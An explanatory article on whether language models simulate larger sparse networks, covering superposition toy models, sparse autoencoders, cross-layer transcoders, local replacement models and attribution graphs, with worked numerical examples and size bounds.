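# Replacement models and the larger sparse network that neural networks may simulate

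## What is the larger sparse network that a model is said to simulate?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained neural networks compute. They found early on that the individual units of a network mostly do not represent one thing each, so a list of what every unit responds to explains very little. In September 2022, a group based mainly at the AI company Anthropic suggested that this happens because a trained network may act as a compressed version of a much larger network, in which each unit does represent one thing and only a few units are active at any moment. Researchers have since built wide, sparsely active substitutes for parts of language models, called replacement models, which are naturally read as attempts to build that larger network. Whether there is such a network to build is still an open question, and the answer depends on exactly what the group proposed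 in 2022.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each token position keeps its own running vector, called the residual stream, through the model's stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

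A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function to get its activation. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by the activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to predict the next token.

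Geometrically, the weighted sum measures how far the stream points along the neuron's input direction.

### Features, superposition and interference

Some neurons, such as the curve detectors in certain image classifiers, respond to a single recognizable thing. This seems to be rare in language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that the meaningful unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They found "feature" surprisingly hard to define. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, so the definition itself refers to a larger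 network.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows very quickly with m. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. This interference is less of a problem when features are sparse, meaning each is inactive on most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Language has many sparse features. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned about several of them, though they presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

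Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that a model simulates a larger sparse network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, gives a simple counterexample. If two features have perpendicular directions in a space of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. The survey also describes work in which random initialization left neurons polysemantic even though the network had enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Stronger evidence therefore requires a case where the features are known in advance.

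### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built such a case. Their input x is a vector of n feature values, each of them zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They intend x to stand for the activations of the idealized larger network. The toy model squeezes it into fewer dimensions and tries to get it back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

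Here h has m entries, with m smaller than n, and each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. If the directions were perpendicular and of length one, Wᵀ would undo W exactly, so it makes sense to reuse W to reconstruct x from h, as the explainer *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

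Without the ReLU, the network is linear. It always keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, because storing more never benefits it. With the ReLU, the network does the same when features are always active, but as the experimenters made the features sparser, it began to store more of them than it had dimensions.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, the directions settle into a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, and all directions have length one. Then WᵀWx gives these scores for features 1 to 5:

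(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees and the −0.81 is the cosine of 144 degrees. The ReLU alone sets the two negative scores to zero. A bias of −0.31 also removes the two positive leaks, but it lowers the score for feature 1 to 0.69. Trained networks make up for this loss by lengthening the directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, a strength of 1 comes back as 1, but a strength of 0.5 comes back as only 0.28.

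When features 1 and 3 are active together, again with directions of length one and a bias of −0.31, each scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias reduces to zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so 0.31 remains after the bias. The output therefore contains feature 2, which was absent, and neither of the features that were present. (Features 1 and 2 are recovered correctly when active together.) At 5 percent activity, about one in ten of the inputs with any active features has more than one, so the errors are worth accepting in exchange for representing three additional features. If all five features were always active, the network would do better to represent only two of them, in perpendicular directions, and in that case it does.

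For directions of length one, the matrix WᵀW equals the identity matrix plus a matrix E, which has zeros on its diagonal and the overlaps between directions everywhere else. So x′ = ReLU(x + Ex + b). In the toy model, the small network adds an interference term Ex to the larger network's values, and the bias and ReLU then remove most of the interference. The same x always produces the same Ex, so the interference resembles noise only in being unrelated to what the affected features mean.

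### From storing to computing

The pentagon only stores features and returns them. A network that simulates another also has to compute with features while they are compressed. Elhage and colleagues tested this with absolute values. Computing one feature's absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons on 100 features, which ranged from −1 to 1 and fell steeply in importance. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature, but when they were sparse enough, each neuron served several, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

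Part of the method is visible in a smaller network. One neuron reads two features with unequal weights, such as 2 and −½, and writes them out with the reciprocal weights. The first feature then interferes strongly with the second feature's output, while the second barely affects the first. Another neuron pushes the second feature's output down only when the interference would be positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

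It is less clear how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a similar task, in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. A network that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 did better than the simple solution of handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the target had also included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it, though their curves come from single runs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixture. With the usual squared error, it handled only half the features. It spread its errors evenly only when they penalized large errors more heavily, for instance by using the fourth power. In that case, 5 to 7 neurons worked on each feature and each neuron worked on 10 to 12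 features. Trained networks can therefore compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the task and the loss.

### What the hypothesis claims

Based on these toy results, Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". They added that it may be possible to think of a trained model as doing the same thing as an imagined, much larger model with exactly the same features and no interference. If someone could list all the feature directions, compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) would with high probability reconstruct the large network's activations from the small network's.

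The experiments show that small ReLU networks can store sparse features in superposition and compute a simple function on them. Everything about real networks is conjecture, and the paper describes it as very unclear which results carry over to them. More toy experiments of this kind could not identify the larger network that a language model might simulate, because the experimenters supply the larger network themselves, as the input x, and test whether a small network can represent it. For a language model, nobody knows x or W, or whether x exists.

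The conjecture bundles five claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

The model has more features than neurons. If it had fewer features than dimensions, and those features didn't line up with individual neurons, its neurons would still be polysemantic. But a rotation could then align each feature with its own neuron, and there would be no reason to posit a larger network.

Few features are active at once. The toy data have this property because the experimenters chose it. A real model might also represent quantities that matter at nearly every token, and those do not fit well in a sparse network.

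The connections between features are sparse. "Highly sparse" in the 2022 sentence covers this only loosely, since the paper varies how often features are active. In the absolute-value task, each output depends on one input, so the larger network has about as few connections as a network can have, but again the experimenters chose the task. A large network could have few active features and still have each feature depend on thousands of earlier ones. Even if such a network existed, it would be of little use to anyone trying to interpret it.

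The toy model has one correct set of features, the columns of W. A language model's activations might instead split into sparse features in many equally good ways.

The original model, the trained network to be explained, equals the sparse network plus interference. In the toy model, every error comes from Ex and the bias. In a language model, the part that a set of features leaves unexplained could contain a different kind of computation, in which case the model would be doing more than simulating the sparse network.

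### A literal and a looser reading

One can take "simulates" literally. Let R be a rule that reads the sparse network's activations off the original model's activations at each layer. Let f be the step that the original model takes from one layer to the next, and F the corresponding step of the sparse network. A literal simulation requires

R(f(h)) ≈ F(R(h))

so that it makes no difference whether one lets the original model take its step and then translates, or translates first and lets the sparse network take its step. This should also hold when somebody alters h by switching a feature on or off.

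The rule R has to be simple, or it could do the computing by itself. Even a simple rule can mislead, because a network may not use everything that can be read from it. Shi and colleagues report a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a linear map can read from suitable random, untrained MLP layers whether both inputs are active, for every pair of inputs.

On the looser reading, the sparse network is a convenient description. A voice recording can be usefully decomposed into sine waves even if nothing produced it by adding sine waves. Similarly, a sparse network could summarize what a model does without matching the steps the model takes. Elhage and colleagues explicitly choose the literal reading for their toy models, where they treat the sparse structure as the "ground truth" and more than a useful interpretation after the fact. Their wording about real models ("in some sense", "can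 be thought of as") is compatible with either reading.

### What one would expect to find

If the hypothesis is true, somebody who builds a good copy of the sparse network should see certain things.

| Test | What to expect if the hypothesis holds | What a failure would tell against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible size | More features than neurons, but no more than the original model's weights could compute with | More features than neurons |
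| Reproduced behavior | The copy, running on its own outputs, makes nearly the same predictions as the original | The copy, or the idea that sparse features suffice |
| A leftover that looks like noise | The remaining differences follow from overlaps between features and have no meaningful structure of their own | The original equals the sparse network plus interference |
| Same response to interventions | Changing a feature in the copy and in the original has the same effects on later layers and on the output | The literal reading |
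| Sparse connections | Each feature depends on few earlier ones, over all inputs and not just on a single prompt | Sparse connections |
| Agreement between independent attempts | Separate efforts arrive at the same features and the same connections | One definite set of features |

Matching the model's predictions is the easiest of these tests to check, but it proves the least, because very different networks can compute the same function. A merely convenient description could pass it, and could even have sparse connections. Agreement between separate attempts, or correct predictions about interventions that weren't used to build the copy, would be harder to explain if there were nothing definite to find.

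### Levels of evidence

In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues give a six-level scale for claims of this sort, from L1 to L6, based on what a result supports about a feature.

A feature is represented (L1) if some procedure can predict its value better with the activations than without them. It is accessible (L2) if a procedure of a stated type can recover its value to a stated accuracy. The type of procedure makes a large difference. Suppose one dimension stores two features, one in the positive direction and one in the negative, and each is active 5 percent of the time at strength 1. A ReLU readout then explains about 95 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50 percent, however sparse the features are. A linear probe can therefore do poorly even when the feature is present.

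Identification (L3) requires recovering the feature directions from samples of the activations, up to order, sign and scale. Functional substitution (L4) requires that the rest of the model behave as before when a reconstruction replaces the real activations. Causal deployment (L5) requires that changing the feature alter behavior through the pathway the explanation names. Mechanistic faithfulness (L6) requires that a feature-based account predict what happens, inside the model and in its output, under changes it was not fitted to.

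A higher level does not always depend on the levels below it. A substitute can preserve the model's behavior even if its features are not the model's own, and one can read feature values accurately without finding the directions that generated them.

Shi and colleagues place replacement methods at functional substitution (L4) and hold that mechanistic faithfulness (L6) needs further tests. Even the L4 evidence needs care, because some replacement models match the original exactly on a given prompt only after their builders add back whatever the sparse features failed to reproduce. Such a match doesn't show how much the features explain. The scale covers claims about features, not the network they are supposed to form, so it has no level for the network's size or the sparsity of its connections.

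The failure of a replacement model should be interpreted as cautiously as its success, because the training method may be at fault and the larger sparse network could still exist. Methods that learn sparse features reward explanations with few active units, and Shi and colleagues describe a case in which this reward alone distorts the result. Two features have perpendicular directions, and the more specific one occurs only together with the more general one. The reward then favors a solution in which the learned unit for the general feature is inactive whenever the specific feature is active, even though the reconstruction is perfect and there is no superposition.

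## How is a replacement model built?

In a language model, unlike in the toy models, researchers can record only the compressed activations. They have to find sparse activations that could have been compressed into these, and rules for computing each layer's sparse activations from those of earlier layers. They began by looking for the sparse activations.

### Rebuilding activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with a single hidden layer that is much wider than its input. It takes a vector h of m activations from some point in the original model, computes a longer vector a of feature activations, and tries to rebuild h from them:

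a = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + b′

Each row of the encoder E is a direction, and feature i becomes active when h points far enough along row i. Each column of the decoder D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The vectors b and b′ are biases. Training adjusts all of these to make the following sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the constant λ. Without this penalty, a wide network has an easy but useless solution, which is to copy h exactly by using two features for each of the m numbers in h, one for positive values and one for negative values. The penalty favors representing each h with a few features that fit it closely.

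Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and describe a trade-off between speed and sparsity. Some older methods search for a good sparse combination of features for each vector separately, which is slow. An SAE's encoder finds one in a single step, but it may use more features than necessary. The compressed-sensing argument of 2022 relied on a separate search for each vector, so an encoder is cruder than the method assumed in the hypothesis.

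In the notation of the literal reading, the encoder is a candidate for R, the rule that computes the sparse network's activations from the original model's. An SAE provides no candidate for F, the sparse network's own step from one layer to the next. Someone could train one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and study how the first SAE's features affect the second's. But these effects pass through the MLP's neurons. An SAE feature is usually a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection between two features changes from input to input. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, we still don't know whether it always does, or whether a feature for English surnames would do the same in other sentences.

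### Replacing a layer's computation

The surname example comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), who got around the problem by changing the training target. Their transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE. It reads the input x of an MLP, but instead of rebuilding x, it tries to produce what the MLP would have produced:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

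Here T(x) is the transcoder's output. A transcoder is itself an MLP, with more hidden units than the original but far fewer of them active, so it can replace the original MLP in the model. It tests the hypothesis much more directly than an SAE does, because it is a concrete proposal for the larger sparse layer that a small dense layer might be simulating.

It also gives the features fixed connections. Feature i in one layer adds its decoder vector dᵢ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation aᵢ. Feature j in a later layer measures how far the stream points along its encoder vector eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j at the same token is therefore

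aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, and it is the same for every input. Only the activation changes.

The features didn't become harder to interpret as a result. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features each from a transcoder and an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They looked at the passages that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing which network it came from, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. These are human judgments based on the strongest activations, so they are only modest evidence that each feature stands for one thing.

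A set of such transcoders, one for each layer, is called a per-layer transcoder (PLT).

### Letting one feature write to several layers

PLTs tend to contain many copies of the same feature. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so information from an early layer has less and less influence unless later layers write it again. A PLT needs a separate feature for each repetition, and anyone tracing the computation has to follow a long chain of near-duplicates.

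Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by letting a feature write to its own layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. They call the result a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For a model with L layers, let xⱼ be what the MLP at layer j reads from the stream and yⱼ what it writes. The features at layer j have activations

aⱼ = JumpReLU(Eⱼxⱼ)

where Eⱼ is that layer's encoder. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature has its own threshold, which training adjusts. Unlike subtracting a bias before a ReLU, which cost the pentagon model part of every feature's strength, a threshold removes small values without shrinking large ones.

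The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer k adds up what all features at layers 1 to k write there:

ŷₖ = D(1→k) a₁ + D(2→k) a₂ + … + D(k→k) aₖ

D(j→k) is the decoder that maps features at layer j to the output of layer k. A feature at layer 1 has L decoder vectors, while a feature at the last layer has only one, so CLTs need many more parameters than PLTs with the same number of features. A PLT is a CLT in which every decoder is zero except those that write to the feature's own layer (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, 2026, a study of image models). Some implementations, including *CLT-Forge* (2026), add bias vectors to the encoder and decoder.

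Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared errors at all layers:

Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖²

The sparsity penalty runs over all layers j and all features i within a layer:

λ Σⱼ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dⱼᵢ‖ · aⱼᵢ)

Here aⱼᵢ is the feature's activation and dⱼᵢ is the list of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, so ‖dⱼᵢ‖ measures how much the feature writes to all layers together. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. The function tanh rises almost in proportion for small inputs and then levels off at 1. Once a feature is clearly active, making it more active adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

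The penalty is lower when duplicate features are merged. Take three features in successive layers, each with activation 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, and let c be 1. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 for each feature, or 2.28 in total. A single feature that writes the same three vectors has a joint decoder length of √3 and a penalty of tanh(1.73) = 0.94. The merged version is also easier to follow. For one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a PLT of the same total size. The original model may not take the shorter route, and the loss does not penalize the CLT for taking a different one.

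### A CLT with three features

A small example is a model with two layers and a residual stream of two numbers, run on a single token without attention. Its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has three features, each with a threshold of 1. Features A and B read the stream at layer 1, and feature C reads it at layer 2.

| Feature | Encoder | Writes to MLP output 1 | Writes to MLP output 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
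| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (−1, 2) | none | (0, 1) |

On some prompt, layer 1 reads x₁ = (3, 0.5), and its original MLP writes y₁ = (0, 2.5). The stream is now their sum, so layer 2 reads x₂ = (3, 3), and its original MLP writes y₂ = (3.5, 3).

Feature A scores 3, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 3. Feature B scores 0.5 and stays at zero. Feature C scores −3 + 6 = 3 and is active at 3. The estimates are then

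ŷ₁ = 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3)

ŷ₂ = 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (3, 3)

The errors, y − ŷ, are (0, −0.5) at layer 1 and (0.5, 0) at layer 2, so the reconstruction loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With c = 1, the penalty for the two active features is λ(tanh(3√2) + tanh(3)), or 1.99λ. A PLT would need a fourth feature, at layer 2, to produce A's output there.

Feature C read the original model's x₂ here. Throughout training, the CLT reads the original model's activations at every layer, so its errors at one layer don't affect its inputs at later layers.

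### The full replacement model

To build a replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model but replace each layer's MLP output with the CLT's estimate ŷₖ. The features read the stream at each layer. The attention layers keep their original weights and compute their attention patterns from the current stream. From the first replaced layer on, the stream contains the CLT's estimates, so later features read inputs that differ from those they were trained on.

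In the example, the replacement writes (0, 3) at layer 1 where the original wrote (0, 2.5), so layer 2 reads (3, 3.5). Feature C's encoder doubles the second number, which also doubles the error, so C now scores −3 + 7 = 4. The output at layer 2 is (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4), and the final stream is (6, 7.5).

Suppose the first number in the final stream is the model's score for the token "yes" and the second is its score for "no". The original ends with (3, 3) + (3.5, 3) = (6.5, 6) and predicts "yes", while the replacement predicts "no". Neither layer's reconstruction was far off, but the errors add up from layer to layer and can flip a close prediction.

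This full replacement model is the natural candidate for the hypothesized sparse network, at least for the MLPs. It is the same network for all inputs, and nothing corrects its errors, so its predictions will match the original model's only if the CLT approximates the MLPs well enough.

### The local replacement model

These accumulated errors are a problem when the main goal is to learn how the original model arrived at a particular answer. For that purpose, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record what it does, and then swap in the CLT with two adjustments.

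Researchers freeze the attention patterns, so each head moves information between tokens with the weights it used in the original run, whatever the stream now contains. Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalizes it by dividing it by a measure of its size. They also freeze this divisor at its recorded value.

For every layer and token, they also compute the error, which is the original MLP's output minus the CLT's estimate on this prompt, and add it to the estimate as a constant. In the example, the constants are (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0).

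| | Original | Full replacement | Local replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP output 1 | (0, 2.5) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) + (0, −0.5) = (0, 2.5) |
| Stream read at layer 2 | (3, 3) | (3, 3.5) | (3, 3) |
| Activation of C | | 4 | 3 |
| MLP output 2 | (3.5, 3) | (3, 4) | (3, 3) + (0.5, 0) = (3.5, 3) |
| Final stream | (6.5, 6) | (6, 7.5) | (6.5, 6) |
| Prediction | yes | no | yes |

The local replacement matches the original exactly. At layer 1, both models receive the same input, and adding the error to the estimate gives the original output: ŷ₁ + (y₁ − ŷ₁) = y₁. Both streams are therefore the same when they reach layer 2. The frozen attention patterns and divisors have the same effect on them as in the original run, so the features at layer 2 get the inputs that were used to compute the layer 2 errors, and the estimate plus its error again equals the original output. The same reasoning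 applies to each later layer.

The exact match does not depend on the quality of the features. If we delete all three features from the example, every estimate is (0, 0), the errors are (0, 2.5) and (3.5, 3), and the final stream is still (6.5, 6). A CLT with random weights would match just as well. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the original model simulates a sparse network, or even that the CLT has learned anything.

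The match also breaks as soon as anything in the run changes. The errors are constants from one run, so they stay fixed when a researcher switches a feature off, whereas the original MLP responds to the change. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a point, where the two agree at the point and drift apart farther away. They also note that matching activations don't guarantee matching mechanisms. Evidence that the mechanisms match has to come from other measurements, such as how much of the output the error terms supply or whether the two models respond similarly to the same intervention.

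### Attribution graphs

The local replacement model holds attention patterns, normalization and errors constant so that the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Between one feature's output and the next feature's input, everything is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so one can split each feature's score into exact contributions from its sources.

An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each token position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Its edges are direct effects. For a source feature s at layer j and token position p, and a target feature t at layer k and position q, the edge is

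A(s→t) = aₛ × Σₙ dₛ(n)ᵀ J(n) eₜ, summed over layers n from j to k − 1

Here aₛ is the activation of the source, dₛ(n) is the vector it writes to the MLP output at layer n, and eₜ is the encoder vector of the target. The sum stops before layer k because t reads the stream before that layer's MLP writes to it. The matrix J(n) describes how a vector that enters the stream at position p after layer n reaches position q at layer k, summed over all routes that avoid other MLPs. On each route, a layer either leaves the vector where it is or passes it through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's fixed matrix. If both features are at the same position and no head is involved, J(n) is the identity matrix (apart from the frozen normalization), and the formula reduces to the activation times a fixed dot product, as for ordinary transcoders.

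In the example, C reads at layer 2, so only what A wrote to MLP output 1 matters. The dot product of A's write vector (0, 1) and C's read vector (−1, 2) is 2, and A has activation 3, so the edge from A to C is 6. The input (3, 0.5) contributes −3 + 1 = −2, and the layer 1 error (0, −0.5) contributes −1. The three contributions add up to 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, which is C's score. In general, a feature's incoming edges add up to its score before the threshold.

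An edge of 6 means that A contributed 6 units to C's score on this prompt. Switching A off in the local replacement model, and changing nothing else, would lower C's score to −3 and make C inactive. If A were on an earlier token and a head carried its vector over unchanged with an attention weight of 0.4, the edge would be 2.4. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes such edges as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and the normalization. They are exact for the local replacement model but are hypotheses about the original model.

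Edges to the output tokens work in the same way. In the example, the input favors "yes" over "no" by 2.5, feature A raises both equally, and feature C favors "no" by 3, so together they favor "no" by 0.5. The two error terms each favor "yes" by 0.5, which changes the answer to "yes". The graph displays the error terms as nodes with no incoming edges, because the replacement doesn't explain how they arose.

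Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the start of a made-up organization's name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph for this completion has three main paths, one from each of the last three words. For example, features for "Digital" promote features for saying a D in the right place, which promote a feature for saying "DAG". Three of the features on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, and the researchers grouped them by hand because they do the same job here.

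The raw graph is too large to read because, with about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers score each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Much of the sparsity in a published graph comes from this pruning.

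### The sizes that researchers have trained

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on two models. For the 18-layer research model, the CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. This model has no MLP in its first layer, so each CLT has only 17 layers, and the largest averages almost 600,000 features per layer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the CLTs had between 300,000 and 30 million features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the 30-million-feature version for the case studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

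Outside groups have worked on smaller models. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a CLT for GPT-2 Small with 49,152 features in each of 12 layers (64 for every dimension of the residual stream), or 589,824 in total. Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders that each cover a single layer.

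The builders choose these sizes and, in large part, the sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average of a few hundred active features per token or fewer, because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs. For Haiku, they raised the sparsity penalty as the CLTs grew, since the number of active features would otherwise have grown too. How well a replacement model performs with few active features can therefore count as a discovery about the original model, but the fact that few are active does not.

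### How the result differs from the hypothesized network

The local replacement model can be written as one very large network in which each feature at each token position is a unit. This network resembles the hypothesized one, but it is different for every prompt because the errors and attention patterns change. The full replacement model is a single network, but it differs from the hypothesized one in how it handles attention, how its features communicate and what it was trained to do.

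The CLT replaces only the MLPs, although the hypothesis concerns the whole model. The full replacement model keeps the original attention heads, which use their dense weights to compute where to attend from the residual stream. An attribution graph treats these attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it can't show that attention went to that word because "Aunt" came before it. If much of a model's computation determines where to attend, even an error-free CLT would leave that computation in its original, compressed form. Some researchers have since tried to replace attention as well.

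The features also still interact through the original residual stream. In the network imagined in 2022, there is no interference, and unrelated features have no connection. In a replacement model, the direct connection between two features is a dot product of two vectors with the same dimension as the stream, perhaps a few thousand. With millions of features, almost none of these products will be exactly zero.

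This is a limit of the construction that better training alone can't remove, as a small case shows. Suppose the sparse network has three features at one layer, each connected with strength 1 to its own successor at the next layer and to nothing else. Its table of connections is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. If the stream has two dimensions, the table of dot products is a 3 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 3 matrix, so its rank is at most 2, and no choice of encoders and decoders can reproduce the identity. The replacement can still get the right activations if the thresholds remove the unwanted contributions, much as the bias did in the pentagon, but its connections will contain interference. To recover the hypothesized network from a replacement model, one would have to separate the real connections from the interference, which the CLT doesn't do.

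The CLT is trained to imitate the output of each MLP, not to match the original model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between reconstruction, how close the transcoder's outputs are to the MLPs', and replacement, how close the whole modified model is to the original. A transcoder can do well on one and poorly on the other, because squared error penalizes a mistake in a direction that no later layer uses as much as a mistake of the same size that changes the answer.

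Training layer by layer has an advantage, however, because it at least ties the replacement to the original's intermediate results, whereas a network trained only to match the final predictions could reach them by any route. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, tried to combine the two approaches. They took transcoders for GPT-2, in a variant that gives each layer an additional linear path from input to output, and trained them further on a mixture of reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and reconstruction barely changed. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines this score as the share of the influence from input to output in an attribution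 graph that passes only through features, not error nodes. So the replacement came closer to the original's predictions, but its features didn't account for more of the computation in the graphs. The team did not take the experiment further and suspects that a heavier weight on reconstruction might have worked better.

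## How large could the simulated network be, and how large is the replacement?

Researchers choose the size of a CLT, so its size can't show how large the simulated network is. We can't work out from theory how many features a language model uses either, but we can derive an upper limit on how many a layer could compute with. That limit depends more on the number of weights in the layer than on the number of neurons.

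### Many ANDs from few neurons

The best-studied task is logical AND. The inputs are m features that are either present (1) or absent (0), with only a few present at a time. For every pair of features, the layer has to compute whether both are present. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair, a layer needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

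Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use far fewer neurons in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so that it becomes active when at least two of its features are present. To check whether features 3 and 8 are both present, they average the outputs of all neurons connected to both. Suppose there are ten such neurons. If only features 3 and 8 are present, all ten output 1 and the average is 1. If only features 3 and 5 are present, the only neurons of the ten that respond are those also connected to feature 5. If there is one such neuron, the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. The error shrinks as more neurons are averaged and grows as more features are present.

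For m features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m if each feature has its own input line. It grows roughly as √m if the inputs are also in superposition, though the paper's abstract gives a larger figure, m to the power 2/3. These formulas describe growth and don't predict the size of a real layer. Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem for separate input lines contains the factor log⁸ m, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

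In a deep network, errors pass from one layer to the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each AND layer with a correction layer that rounds noisy values back toward 0 or 1. With these correction layers, a network of width d can emulate a sparse circuit of width about d^1.5 through many layers, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. In GPT-2 Small, small changes to an activation vector barely change the output, which is weak evidence that real models do something similar. But the theory covers only features that are sparse and either on or off, and Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

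### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how few neurons a network needs to perform a given task. One of their tasks is rewiring, in which each of m′ input features must activate one particular output feature and the pairing is arbitrary.

Identifying one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The activations therefore need very few neurons to store which feature is present, and that number grows only with log m′, where m′ is the number of features. To do the rewiring, however, the weights have to contain the whole table, which has a million entries of about 20 bits each, or 20 million bits. The weights need more storage because they hold the rules for every feature, while the activations only describe the few present on the current input.

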